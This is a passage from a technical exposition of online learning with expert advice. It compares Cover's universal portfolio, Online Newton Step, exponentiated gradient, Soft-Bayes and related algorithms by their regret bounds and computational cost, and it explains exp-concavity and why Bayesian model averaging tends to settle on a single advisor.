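We can remove the extra 1 by using copies of every size instead of just one. For a mixture drawn uniformly from the simplex, let ε be the size of the smallest copy that contains it. The probability that this size is below any given ε is $\varepsilon^{K-1}$, so the ratio of the learner's wealth to the best mixture's is at least

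$$\int_0^1 (K-1)\,\varepsilon^{K-2}(1-\varepsilon)^T\,d\varepsilon=\binom{T+K-1}{K-1}^{-1}.$$

The regret is therefore at most the logarithm of this binomial coefficient, which is never more than (K − 1) ln(T + 1). Orabona proves the same bound in a different way.

The argument requires only that returns are non-negative and that at least one mixture never gives the actual outcome a probability of zero. It holds regardless of how the outcomes arise or whether the advisors are honest.

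For A and B at T = 100, the bound guarantees a regret of at most ln 101, or about 4.6 nats. The best mixture beats both advisors by 51.1 nats, so the universal portfolio must beat them by at least 46. Its actual regret on this sequence, computed from the integral, is only 1.9 nats, and its total loss is 71.2.

The actual regret is smaller than the bound because the proof counts only the mixtures closest to q\*, those with a weight on A between about 0.495 and 0.505. The total loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so any mixture with a weight between 0.44 and 0.56 loses less than half a nat more than the best one over 100 rounds.

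### Choosing the prior

A uniform prior does worst when the best mixture is at a corner. Suppose advisor A gives probability 1 to every outcome that occurs, and advisor B gives it probability 0. The best mixture puts all its weight on A and loses nothing. The universal portfolio averages over every weight q on A, so its wealth after T rounds is $\int_0^1 q^T dq=1/(T+1)$ and its regret is exactly ln(T + 1). The loss isn't flat near the corner, so a mixture has to be within about 1/T of it to do nearly as well as the best.

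Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, improve on this by using a Dirichlet(1/2) prior, which puts more of its probability near the edges and corners. For two advisors its density is $1/(\pi\sqrt{q(1-q)})$. The probability within a small distance ε of a corner is then about $(2/\pi)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, much more than the ε that a uniform prior puts there. This halves the main term of the bound:

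$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \frac{K-1}{2}\ln(T+1)+\ln 2.$$

The table gives the guarantees in nats, using the slightly sharper exact forms in Orabona's book. The third column gives the regret bound for Bayesian averaging over advisors, measured against the best single advisor.

| Advisors | Rounds | Best single advisor | Best mixture, uniform prior | Best mixture, Dirichlet(1/2) prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
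| 2 | 100 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.3 | 29.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 49.4 | 28.5 |

The Dirichlet(1/2) prior has the better guarantee, but its regret is larger than the uniform prior's on some sequences. For A and B, where the best mixture is in the middle, its regret after 100 rounds is about 2.3 nats, compared with 1.9 for the uniform prior.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Suppose there are two advisors, A and B, and in every round one gives the outcome probability 1 and the other gives it 0. Over T rounds, there are $2^T$ possible sequences of who is right. The learner's wealth on a sequence is the product of the weights it put on the right advisor. Because its weights sum to one in every round, its wealths over all the sequences also sum to one. If A is right n times, the best mixture puts n/T on A and has wealth $(n/T)^n(1-n/T)^{T-n}$.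 For T = 100, the best mixture's wealths over all the sequences sum to about 13.2. So on at least one sequence, the best mixture has at least 13.2 times the learner's wealth, and the learner's regret is at least ln 13.2, or 2.6 nats, compared with the Dirichlet(1/2) guarantee of 2.9.

*Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard, 2022) reports a lower bound for K advisors that grows like ((K − 1)/2) ln T. This matches the main term of Cover and Ordentlich's upper bound, so the gap between the two bounds does not grow with T.

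Whether a guarantee of this size is useful depends on how much the best mixture gains over the best single advisor. A and B are an extreme case, where that gain exceeds ln(T + 1) from the sixth round onwards. Aitchison and colleagues measured far smaller gains for language models. Their gain of 2.7 points from adding a less similar model is about 0.019 nats per question, or 2.1 nats over their 113 questions. Even with two advisors, the Dirichlet(1/2) guarantee allows the learner to fall up to 2.9 nats behind the best mixture over 113 questions. At that rate of gain, the guarantee alone would ensure that the learner beat the better advisor only after about 170 questions, and later with more advisors.

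The bound looks much better when each round is a single word. Blum and Kalai suggested in 1997 that these algorithms could combine the predictions of statistical language models, and noted that the guarantees are more striking there than for investments. With ten models and a million words, the Dirichlet(1/2) version is guaranteed to lose at most about 60 nats more than the best fixed mixture in total, or 0.00006 nats per word.

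### Different mixtures for different situations

Cover and Ordentlich also consider a learner who sees a signal before each round, such as the topic of the question. The comparator can then use a different fixed mixture for each value of the signal. If the signal has S possible values, the learner can run a separate universal portfolio for each, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{S(K-1)}{2}\ln(T+1)+S\ln 2.$$

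For A and B, let the signal be whether the round is odd or even. The best comparator follows A on odd rounds and B on even ones, and loses 10.5 nats over 100 rounds. The regret bound is 6.0 nats, so the learner loses at most 16.5 nats, compared with 69.3 for the best single mixture. However, the bound grows in proportion to S, the number of values the signal can take. A signal with many values that has little to do with which advisor is right can therefore raise the bound by more than it reduces the comparator's loss.

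In a real market, the advisors might recommend portfolios rather than forecast probabilities. Vovk and Watkins (1998) study this case in *Universal Portfolio Selection*. Each advisor's recommended portfolio earns a daily return, so a learner can treat the advisors as assets. If it divides its money among them once and leaves it there, its regret against the best advisor is at most ln K. It can instead run the universal portfolio over them, which lets it compete with the best fixed mixture of their recommendations.

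### The cost of the integral

The main weakness of Cover's algorithm is that it has to compute an integral over the simplex. This is easy with two advisors, because W(q) is a polynomial in a single variable and each round multiplies it by a linear factor. With K advisors, the polynomial after T rounds has up to $\binom{T+K-1}{K-1}$ coefficients, the same number that appears in the regret bound. For ten advisors and 1,000 rounds, that is about $3\times10^{21}$.

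A learner could instead average randomly drawn mixtures, but the volume argument implies that this can fail. When the best mixture is near a corner, the good mixtures may fill only about $T^{-(K-1)}$ of the simplex, so the learner might need about $T^{K-1}$ draws to find one. Using a random walk over the simplex to sample more often from mixtures that have done well avoids the exponential dependence on K. But Jézéquel and colleagues put the running time of the fastest known method of this kind at about $K^4(T+K)^{14}$ steps per round, which they judge too slow for practical use. They add that newer sampling techniques would help but would probably still leave a prohibitive dependence on T.

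### Why faster algorithms struggle with log loss

Most fast algorithms don't keep track of every mixture. They look at the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss would change if the learner shifted its weights slightly, and adjust the weights accordingly. For log loss, the part of the gradient that belongs to advisor k is

$$-\frac{x_{k,t}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,x_{j,t}}.$$

The gradient can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the learner puts 0.999 of its weight on one advisor, which then gives the outcome a probability of 0.001, while the other advisor gives it 0.9. The mixture's probability is about 0.0019, and the gradient for the second advisor is about −474. An algorithm that uses such a large gradient without scaling it down can move nearly all the weight to the second advisor after one round, then incur a huge loss if the advisors swap roles again.

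The standard regret bounds for gradient methods such as exponentiated gradient and Online Newton Step grow in proportion to G, the largest gradient. *Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2017) shows that this is a weakness of exponentiated gradient itself, not just a loose proof, by constructing sequences on which its regret grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

The learner can limit the gradients by mixing a small share γ of equal weights into its weights each round. Every advisor then has a weight of at least γ/K, so no gradient exceeds K/γ. But the mixing can add about γ nats of loss per round, or γT over T rounds. Reducing γ lowers this added loss but allows larger gradients. Mhammedi and Rakhlin report that even with the best choice of γ, the regret bound grows like √T rather than ln T.

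Another option is to assume that the gradients are bounded. If every forecast lies between 0.01 and 0.99, for example, no gradient exceeds 99. The learner could enforce this by moving more extreme forecasts to those limits, but an advisor who is always certain and always right would then lose 0.01 nats per round. The universal portfolio doesn't need such limits because it compares the full losses of the mixtures instead of using gradients.

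### Algorithms that need no gradient bound

Soft-Bayes is the simplest of these algorithms. Its weights follow the rule

$$w_{k,t+1}=w_{k,t}\Big(1-\eta+\eta\,\frac{x_{k,t}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}x_{j,t}}\Big),$$

where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian averaging over the advisors. A smaller η moves the weights only part of the way towards the Bayesian ones, which Orseau and colleagues describe as slowing Bayes down. No advisor's weight can rise by more than η in a round, and an advisor who gives the outcome probability zero still keeps a fraction 1 − η of its weight. In the example with the gradient of −474, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the second advisor's weight from 0.001 to 0.048, whereas full Bayesian updating would raise it to 0.474.

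The Soft-Bayes update takes only about K steps, but the regret bound grows like √(KT ln K) instead of K ln T. On A and B, with η = 0.1, Soft-Bayes has a regret of about 3.3 nats after 100 rounds, not much worse than the universal portfolio's.

For many years, every algorithm that achieved logarithmic regret without assuming a bound on the gradients was a version of Cover's. *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (Luo, Wei and Zheng, 2018) introduced the first exception, Ada-BARRONS. It takes gradient-based steps with a penalty that keeps weights away from zero, and it restarts whenever the gradients turn out to be larger than its current settings allow for. To check whether it should restart, it solves an optimisation problem over past rounds, so each round takes longer than the last.

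Mhammedi and Rakhlin removed this check in AdaMix+DONS. Their algorithm runs several copies of a similar method, started at different times, and pools them. If a restart at some point would have helped, a copy that started around then is already running. The number of copies in use grows only like ln T, and each copy replaces the exact optimisation with an approximate step that takes little computation.

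VB-FTRL, from Jézéquel and colleagues, stays closer to Cover's idea. If L(w) is the total past loss of mixture w and H(w) is the matrix of its second derivatives, a standard approximation for the integral of $e^{-L}$ near w is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-L(w)}}{\sqrt{\det H(w)}}.$$

The first part measures how well w has done. The second part is large when the loss is flat around w, meaning that many neighbouring mixtures have done about as well. VB-FTRL chooses weights that make the past loss small, with one penalty on the logarithm of this determinant and another on weights close to zero. It therefore accounts for the volume of good mixtures without computing the integral. Researchers had conjectured that the penalty near zero would be enough without the determinant penalty, but a later counterexample showed that the regret can then grow in proportion to $2^K$.

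The table compares how the algorithms' regret bounds and running times grow. It omits constant factors and, for running times, some logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Regret against the best mixture | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio | K ln T | K⁴T¹⁴ |
| Soft-Bayes | √(KT ln K) | K |
| Ada-BARRONS | K² (ln T)⁴ | K²·⁵T |
| AdaMix+DONS | K² (ln T)⁵ | K³ (ln T)² |
| VB-FTRL | K ln T | K²T |

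The powers of ln T make the AdaMix+DONS bound large. If we ignore the constants, then with ten advisors and 1,000 rounds its bound of K²(ln T)⁵ is about 1.6 million, while the Soft-Bayes bound of √(KT ln K) is about 150. The AdaMix+DONS bound becomes smaller only after about 10¹⁹ rounds. These are worst-case bounds, and AdaMix+DONS may do much better in practice, but its logarithmic regret is not a reason to prefer it for any realistic number of rounds.

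VB-FTRL looks like the best choice for a moderate number of advisors. Its regret bound is of the same order as Cover's, and Jézéquel and colleagues estimate that a personal computer could run it with thousands of advisors and thousands of rounds. But it has to keep the whole history and slows down as the history grows. With very many advisors or a very long stream of words, Soft-Bayes may be the only practical option of the three.

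Recent work does not seem to have improved on this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) still listed VB-FTRL and AdaMix+DONS as the two best trade-offs between regret and computation for a fixed comparator. Their own results are about mixtures that change over time.

Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, apply the guarantee to statistical tests in which a researcher bets against a hypothesis and treats growing wealth as evidence that it is false. They prove that, for a broad class of such tests, betting with a universal portfolio makes wealth grow at the best possible long-run rate when the hypothesis is false. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses the algorithm to adjust prediction ranges as data arrive, so that they contain the true value about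 as often as intended. Both applications need only two assets, so the integral is over a line segment and is easy to compute.

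## Which losses allow logarithmic regret, and how is it achieved?

Cover's universal portfolio achieves logarithmic regret against the best mixture under log loss. The same method works for any loss with a curvature property called exp-concavity. Squared loss also has this property, but absolute and linear losses don't, and for those every algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √T.

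### Exp-concavity

For any number α above zero, a loss ℓ can be converted into a score, exp(−αℓ), which is 1 when the loss is zero and falls towards 0 as the loss grows. The loss is α-exp-concave if this score is a concave function of the prediction, meaning that the score of any weighted average of predictions is at least the same weighted average of their scores.

Under log loss with α = 1, the score is the probability p that the forecast gave to the outcome. Its graph is a straight line, which only just counts as concave.

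Under squared loss, the score exp(−α(p − y)²) is a bell curve centred on the outcome y. The curve is concave within a distance of 1/√(2α) from the centre and convex beyond it. If forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, no error exceeds 1, so α = 1/2 is the largest value that keeps the whole range inside the concave part.

Absolute loss fails for every α. Suppose the outcome is 0, two advisors forecast 0 and 1, and α = 1. Their scores are 1 and 0.368, which average 0.684, but the average forecast, 0.5, scores only 0.607. A smaller α makes the curve straighter, but it remains convex. Linear losses fail for the same reason.

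Differentiating the score twice turns the definition into a test that is easier to use. A smooth loss is α-exp-concave exactly when

$$\ell''(p)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\ell'(p)^2,$$

so the loss has to be curved wherever it is steep.

| Loss | Squared slope | Curvature | Largest α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, −ln p | 1/p² | 1/p² | 1 |
| Squared loss, (p − y)², on [0, 1] | 4(p − y)² | 2 | 1/2 |
| Absolute loss | 1 | 0 away from the kink | none |
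| Linear loss with slope c | c² | 0 | none |

The value of α depends on the units and the range of possible errors. Kamalaruban, Williamson and Zhang (2018) note in *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* that multiplying a loss by a number divides its α by that number. If temperature forecasts can be wrong by up to 10 °C, squared loss in squared degrees has α = 1/200, because the bell curve must be wide enough to cover errors of that size. Squared loss has no valid α if the errors are unlimited.

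### Averaging forecasts preserves exp-concavity

The learner chooses weights, so we need to know how the loss depends on them. The mixture's forecast is linear in the weights, and a concave function of a linear function is concave. A loss that is α-exp-concave in the forecast is therefore also α-exp-concave in the weights, for any number of advisors.

Strong convexity, a more familiar condition, isn't preserved in this way. It requires the loss to curve by at least some fixed amount in every direction. But if two advisors make the same forecast, moving weight from one to the other changes nothing, so the loss is flat in that direction. With three or more advisors, each round's loss has at least one flat direction, because it depends on the weights only through a single number, the combined forecast. Hazan, Kalai and colleagues show in *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization*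 that gradient descent has logarithmic regret for strongly convex losses, but they needed the weaker condition of exp-concavity to cover problems like this one.

The result also depends on averaging the forecasts themselves. A learner could instead average the log odds of yes/no forecasts, which produces a logarithmic pool. Log loss as a function of the log odds is called logistic loss, and *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (2026) gives its α as $e^{-B}$ when the log odds stay between −B and B. For forecasts between 0.01 and 0.99, α is 1/99, compared with 1 for averaging the probabilities, so a general regret bound proportional to 1/α is 99 times larger.

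Expressing predictions on a different scale can also help. Kamalaruban and colleagues study mixable losses, a wider class than exp-concave losses that also allows small regret against the best single advisor. They show how to re-express predictions for yes/no events so that a mixable loss becomes exp-concave with the same constant. However, a fixed mixture on the new scale combines predictions differently from a fixed average of probabilities, so the comparator changes too.

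### Why curvature turns √T into ln T

Suppose one advisor always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and a fair coin decides the outcome. Under absolute loss, every forecast has an expected loss of 0.5, so the learner's expected total over 1,000 tosses is 500 whatever it does. But one side will usually come up more often than the other, by about 25 tosses on average, and the advisor who forecast that side loses about 12.6 less than 500. The learner's expected regret is therefore about 12.6, and over T tosses it grows like 0.4√T. Hazan and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that √T regret is unavoidable for linear losses, even without an adversary.

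Hindsight helps much less under squared loss. The best fixed mixture forecasts the observed frequency of ones, which is typically within about 1/√T of 0.5. Its total advantage over a constant forecast of 0.5 is T times the square of that difference, which averages exactly 0.25 for any number of rounds T.

A learner that doesn't know the coin is fair has to estimate the frequency as it goes. After t tosses, its estimate has an average squared error of 1/(4t), which is also its expected extra loss on the next round. Over T rounds, this extra loss adds up to about (ln T)/4. Under a curved loss, small errors in the weights therefore add very little loss, and the errors shrink quickly enough that the total extra loss grows only logarithmically.

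### Exponential weights over the simplex

To extend Cover's algorithm to any α-exp-concave loss, we replace the wealth of each mixture with its score. Let $L_{t-1}(q)$ be the total loss of mixture q before round t. The learner uses the weights

$$w_t=\frac{\int_\Delta q\,e^{-\alpha L_{t-1}(q)}\,dq}{\int_\Delta e^{-\alpha L_{t-1}(q)}\,dq}.$$

For log loss with α = 1, this is the universal portfolio with a uniform prior. Hazan and colleagues prove that

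$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \frac{K-1}{\alpha}\ln(T+1)+\frac1\alpha.$$

The proof is the volume argument again, and it uses exp-concavity twice. The learner's weights are an average over mixtures, so concavity makes its score on each round at least the average of the mixtures' scores. Concavity also ensures that a mixture close to the best one, at $(1-\varepsilon)q^*+\varepsilon v$, scores at least (1 − ε) times as much as the best mixture on every round. The rest of the argument is the same as for wealth. Counting copies of every size again removes the last term, which leaves

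$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \frac1\alpha\ln\binom{T+K-1}{K-1}\ \le\ \frac{K-1}{\alpha}\ln(T+1).$$

No bound on the gradients is necessary. For squared loss on [0, 1], the regret is at most 2(K − 1) ln(T + 1).

Over 100 rounds, the best mixture of advisors A and B has a total squared loss 16 lower than either advisor's. The bound limits the learner's regret to 9.2, so the learner is certain to beat both advisors. Its actual regret on this sequence is about 0.6.

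### Online Newton Step

Online Newton Step avoids the costly integral over the simplex by storing only the current weights and a K × K matrix. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of round t's loss with respect to the weights. The algorithm starts with $A_0=\varepsilon I$, where I is the identity matrix, and after each round it updates

$$A_t=A_{t-1}+g_tg_t^\top,\qquad w_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(w_t-\frac1\gamma A_t^{-1}g_t\Big).$$

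Here γ is a constant that sets the step size, and Π projects the result back onto the simplex.

The matrix records how strongly past losses responded to changes in the weights. For any direction v, the number $v^\top A_tv$ is ε times the squared length of v, plus the sum of the squares of $g_s\cdot v$ over past rounds. If moving the weights along v has often changed the loss a lot, this number is large and the algorithm takes small steps in that direction. If two advisors nearly always agree, the number is small for the direction that moves weight from one to the other. The algorithm may then take large steps in that direction, but they barely change its forecasts.

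A step can move the weights outside the simplex. In the A and B example with γ = 1/2 and ε = 8, the first step takes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.704 and 0.523, which sum to more than one. The algorithm then picks the point x of the simplex that minimises $(x-y)^\top A_t(x-y)$, where y is the result of the step. This gives weights of 0.596 and 0.404. Because this distance depends on $A_t$, the correction changes the weights least in the directions where past losses were most sensitive to them.

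For squared loss, we can see where the logarithm comes from in a few lines. Let e be the mixture's error on a round, and let s be its forecast minus that of some fixed mixture u. The difference between their losses is

$$e^2-(e-s)^2=2es-s^2.$$

The first term, 2es, is the difference we would get if we replaced the loss with its tangent, and it equals $g_t\cdot(w_t-u)$. Curvature then subtracts s². Because no error exceeds 1, s² is at least (2es)²/4. Koolen (2024), in *Machine Learning Theory 2024 Lecture 11*, calls such a term a "quadratic bonus" and derives one for every exp-concave loss with bounded gradients. This term offsets the cost of letting the matrix grow and the steps shrink. With γ = 1/2 and equal starting weights, what remains is

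$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{4}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t^\top A_t^{-1}g_t.$$

Each term of the sum compares the new gradient with everything the matrix already contains in that direction. If all the gradients had the same size and direction, the t-th term would be about 1/t, and the sum would be about ln T. With K directions to learn about, the total is at most K ln(1 + 4T/ε). Setting ε = 4K gives

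$$\text{regret}\ \le\ K\Big(1+\ln\Big(1+\frac TK\Big)\Big).$$

The general bounds need two more quantities. G is the largest possible length of a gradient, and D is the diameter of the set of weights, which is √2 for the simplex. Hazan and colleagues prove a bound of

$$3\Big(\frac1\alpha+4GD\Big)K\ln T$$

for any α-exp-concave loss. In his textbook, Hazan gives 5(1/α + GD)K ln T. Koolen's bound is max(1/α, 2GD) · K(1 + ln(1 + T/(16K²))), but there D is the radius of the set instead of its diameter.

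These bounds grow at similar rates, but their constants differ greatly. For squared loss with ten advisors and 1,000 rounds, the bound from Hazan and colleagues is about 7,800 and the textbook's is about 3,800. Neither is informative, because the learner cannot lose more than 1,000 in total. Koolen's bound is about 190, and the calculation specific to squared loss gives 56. Anyone using these guarantees to decide whether mixing is worthwhile should therefore calculate the constant for their own loss.

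Under log loss G has no limit, so these bounds don't apply.

### Exponentiated gradient

Exponentiated gradient is cheaper still. It stores only the weights and multiplies each of them by a factor that depends on the gradient:

$$w_{k,t+1}=\frac{w_{k,t}\,e^{-\eta g_{k,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta g_{j,t}}}.$$

The weights stay positive and sum to one, so the algorithm needs no separate projection. For squared loss, the gradient for advisor k is $2(\hat p_t-y_t)p_{k,t}$. If the mixture's forecast was too low, the advisors with the highest forecasts gain weight, even if some of them were further from the outcome than the mixture was. The algorithm gives more weight to advisors who move the mixture in the right direction, regardless of their individual accuracy.

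Hazan's book gives a regret bound of 2√(2T ln K) when every component of the gradient lies between 0 and 1. Sharpening the analysis with Hoeffding's inequality gives √(T ln K/2), which is four times smaller. Both bounds are proportional to the range of the components, which is 2 for squared loss, so the sharper bound becomes √(2T ln K).

The loss only needs to be convex with bounded gradients, so the guarantee also covers absolute loss. The learning rate η has to be tuned to the number of rounds, and the bound does not improve when the loss is curved. But the bound grows very slowly with the number of advisors K, because it depends on K only through ln K, which measures how far equal weights are from putting all the weight on one advisor.

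On A and B, the regret of all three algorithms is far below their guaranteed bounds. After 100 rounds, it is about 0.6 for exponential weights over the simplex (bound 9.2), 1.6 for Online Newton Step (bound 9.9) and 1.0 for exponentiated gradient (bound 11.8).

### A few advisors or many

The table compares the regret bounds against the best mixture under squared loss on [0, 1], using the best constants derived above.

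| Advisors | Rounds | Exponential weights over the simplex | Online Newton Step | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 99 | 56 | 68 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 659 | 340 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,763 | 1,693 | 118 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 182 | 102 | 679 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,561 | 791 | 960 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 11,202 | 5,615 | 1,175 |

With ten advisors, going from 1,000 rounds to 100,000 multiplies the exponentiated gradient bound by ten but less than doubles the Online Newton Step bound. Over 100,000 rounds, Online Newton Step has the better bound for up to about 100 advisors, but with 1,000 advisors, exponentiated gradient's bound is almost five times better.

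Someone pooling a handful of AI models would therefore prefer a Newton-type method for a long series of questions. If the pool contains every combination of many models and many prompts, exponentiated gradient is the safer choice. This comparison relies on upper bounds, and as A and B show, the algorithms may do much better and may rank differently on a particular series of questions.

### Faster Newton-type methods

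Most of the computation in Online Newton Step goes into the projection. Updating the matrix inverse takes about K² steps per round, because each round adds only one gradient. The projection takes about K³ steps or more in practice, and the algorithm may need one in every round.

*A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) reduces the number of slow projections with an algorithm called LightONS. The algorithm keeps an internal copy of the weights that can move outside the allowed set, up to about twice as far from the centre as the set extends. It performs the slow projection only when the copy goes further than that, which can happen a number of times that grows like √T instead of T. Each round, it predicts with the allowed weights nearest to the copy in ordinary distance, which are quick to find. It also adjusts the gradient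 to penalise staying outside the set.

LightONS reduces the total running time from about K³T steps to K²T + K³√(T ln T), and its regret bound still grows like K ln T. A 2023 method had a similar running time, but Wang and colleagues calculate that the main term of its regret bound can be about 25 times larger. LightONS is also similar enough to the original algorithm to replace it in methods built on it. But it still depends on bounded gradients, so it doesn't solve the problem with log loss.

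The saving also matters when a learner uses independent examples to find good fixed weights. Online Newton Step needs about K/ε examples to get within ε of the best weights, which takes roughly K⁴/ε steps in total. In 2013, Tomer Koren asked whether any method could take fewer steps. LightONS does, with about K³/ε. Koren also asked whether K²/ε steps would be enough. That question remains open, though Wang and colleagues conjecture that the answer is no.

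### Matching the best advisor or the best mixture on independent data

Suppose the learner has n past examples, drawn independently from the same source, and wants weights that predict well on a new one. The learner's excess loss is its expected loss on the new example minus the comparator's.

The learner runs an online algorithm over the n examples and then uses the average of the weights from every round. If the loss is convex, the expected excess loss of this average is at most the regret bound divided by n. This bound is of order K(ln n)/n for Online Newton Step and √((ln K)/n) for exponentiated gradient.

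Statisticians have worked out the best possible rates for squared loss with bounded outcomes and predictions. For matching the best single advisor, the rate is (ln K)/n. For matching the best mixture, Lecué (2013), in *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem*, gives it as

$$\frac Kn\ \text{ if }K\le\sqrt n,\qquad \sqrt{\frac1n\ln\frac{eK}{\sqrt n}}\ \text{ if }K>\sqrt n.$$

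The two cases correspond closely to the two kinds of online bound. With few advisors, learning each weight adds about 1/n to the loss.

When the number of advisors K is large, the learner doesn't need every weight exactly. Suppose we draw m advisors at random according to the best weights and average their forecasts equally. For forecasts in [0, 1], this adds at most 1/(4m) to the expected squared loss, so some equal-weight average of m advisors, possibly with repeats, is nearly as good as the best mixture. There are at most $K^m$ such averages, and finding a good one adds about m(ln K)/n to the loss. Choosing m to balance this against the 1/(4m) term gives a rate of roughly √((ln K)/n).

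Lecué proves that a simple method, stacking, achieves the best rate in both cases. The learner picks the weights whose mixture would have had the lowest total squared loss on the past examples. Earlier methods with the same guarantee had to combine a number of candidate mixtures that grew exponentially with K, so they were impractical.

### Why choosing a single advisor is slower

Under squared loss, mixing advisors helps even when the goal is only to match the best single one. Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by Mirror Averaging*, prove that no rule that must select one advisor, such as picking the one with the best record, can guarantee an excess loss below order √((ln K)/n), while rules that mix can reach (ln K)/n.

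To see the difference with two advisors, suppose one always forecasts 0, the other always forecasts 1, and the outcome is 1 with probability 0.5025. The second advisor is better, with an expected squared loss of 0.4975 compared with 0.5025. After 10,000 examples, the observed frequency of ones has a standard error of 0.005, twice the bias of 0.0025, so the advisor with the better record is the wrong one about 31% of the time. Choosing the wrong advisor adds 0.005 to the expected loss, so a learner that follows the better record has an expected excess loss of about 0.0015. A learner that mixes the two equally has an expected loss of 0.25, about half that of the better advisor, without needing to know which advisor is better.

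The smallest bias that a learner can reliably detect from n examples is of order 1/√n, so choosing wrongly increases the loss by an amount of the same order. In the proof for K advisors, one advisor is better than the rest by an amount proportional to √((ln K)/n). The others are all equally bad, but the luckiest of them will often have a better record than the best advisor.

The ambiguity decomposition implies that a mixture of two almost equally good advisors gains most when they often disagree. A selection rule also does worst in these cases, because choosing the wrong advisor adds little loss when the two rarely disagree.

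Juditsky and colleagues study a mixing rule that gives each advisor a weight proportional to exp(−L/β), where L is the advisor's total loss so far, and then averages the weights over all rounds. If the loss is α-exp-concave, setting β = 1/α gives an excess loss of at most (ln K)/(αn), which is 0.00014 for the two advisors above. The rule uses the same exponential weighting of individual advisors that keeps regret against the best single advisor constant, however many rounds there are.

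The table shows how the rates compare for 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

| Advisors | Best single advisor, selecting one | Best single advisor, mixing | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.0007 | 0.018 |

With ten advisors, learning the best mixture incurs about a fifteenth of the regret of selecting one advisor, even though the best mixture is harder to match. With 1,000 advisors, competing with the best mixture incurs about 26 times as much regret as mixing to compete with the best single advisor, so it is worthwhile only if the best mixture outperforms the best single advisor by enough to offset the extra regret.

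### A good average can hide bad runs

The (ln K)/n rate for exponential weights is an average over possible data sets, so it doesn't guarantee a small excess loss on any single one. Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, discuss Audibert's result that the same rule can have an excess loss of order 1/√n with a probability that doesn't vanish as n grows. The average is still small because the mixture beats the best advisor on other data sets, and those negative excess losses offset the bad cases.

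Van der Hoeven and colleagues fix this by changing how the algorithm scores the advisors. In each round, it takes the midpoint between an advisor's forecast and the learner's own forecast, and charges the advisor the loss of that midpoint. An advisor then does well if its forecast would improve the learner's current one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting excess loss for squared loss on [0, 1] is at most

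$$\frac{4\ln K+16\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For ten advisors, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 0.0057. Most of that comes from the confidence requirement, and only 0.0009 depends on the number of advisors. Lecué's guarantee for stacking also holds with high probability, so a learner that aims for the best mixture of a small pool doesn't need this correction.

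## Why does Bayesian weighting settle on one advisor, and what does aiming at the mixture cost?

Bayesian model averaging, the standard method in statistics, weights each advisor by its own record rather than by how well it predicts in combination with the others. It usually ends with almost all its weight on one advisor, so it loses any gain from mixing. A learner that competes with the best mixture can keep that gain, but learning the weights adds prediction error, which can exceed the gain when the series is short or the pool is large.

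### The Bayesian update and its bound

The learner starts with equal weights and updates them after each round using $x_{k,t}$, the probability that advisor k gave to what happened:

$$w_{k,t+1}=\frac{w_{k,t}\,x_{k,t}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,x_{j,t}}.$$

If exactly one advisor gives the true probabilities, and each was equally likely to be that advisor at the start, each of these weights is the posterior probability that its advisor is the correct one.

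The denominator is the probability that the learner's own mixture gave to the outcome. The ratio of advisor k's probability to the learner's is therefore $w_{k,t+1}/w_{k,t}$. When we take logarithms and add up over T rounds, all the intermediate weights cancel:

$$\text{learner's total loss}-\text{advisor }k\text{'s total loss}=\ln\frac{w_{k,T+1}}{w_{k,1}}=\ln\big(K\,w_{k,T+1}\big).$$

No weight exceeds 1, so the regret against any advisor over the whole series is at most ln K, which is 1.6 nats for five advisors and 4.6 for a hundred.

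*Bayesian Ensembling* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2025) states the result as an equality because this also gives a lower bound on the regret. When K advisors start with equal weights, the one with the lowest total loss finishes with the largest weight, which is at least 1/K, so the regret against it cannot be negative. This means Bayesian averaging cannot beat the best advisor over the whole series, even when a simple average of the advisors would do so easily.

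Bayesian weighting can lose more than an equal mixture when two advisors take turns being accurate. For example, advisor A might give the event that occurs a probability of 0.9 on odd rounds and 0.1 on even rounds, while advisor B does the reverse. The learner's weight on A is then 0.5 before each odd round and 0.9 before each even round, when A does badly. The learner loses 0.693 nats on odd rounds and 1.715 on even ones, an average of 1.204, which is the same as A or B alone. An equal mixture loses 0.693 nats every round, so the learner's regret against it grows by an average of 0.511 nats a round for as long as the pattern continues.

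### Why one advisor ends up with nearly all the weight

The weights in that example keep returning to one half because A and B are exactly tied after every second round. In general, the ratio of two advisors' weights is the exponential of the difference between their total losses:

$$\frac{w_{i,t+1}}{w_{j,t+1}}=e^{L_{j,t}-L_{i,t}},$$

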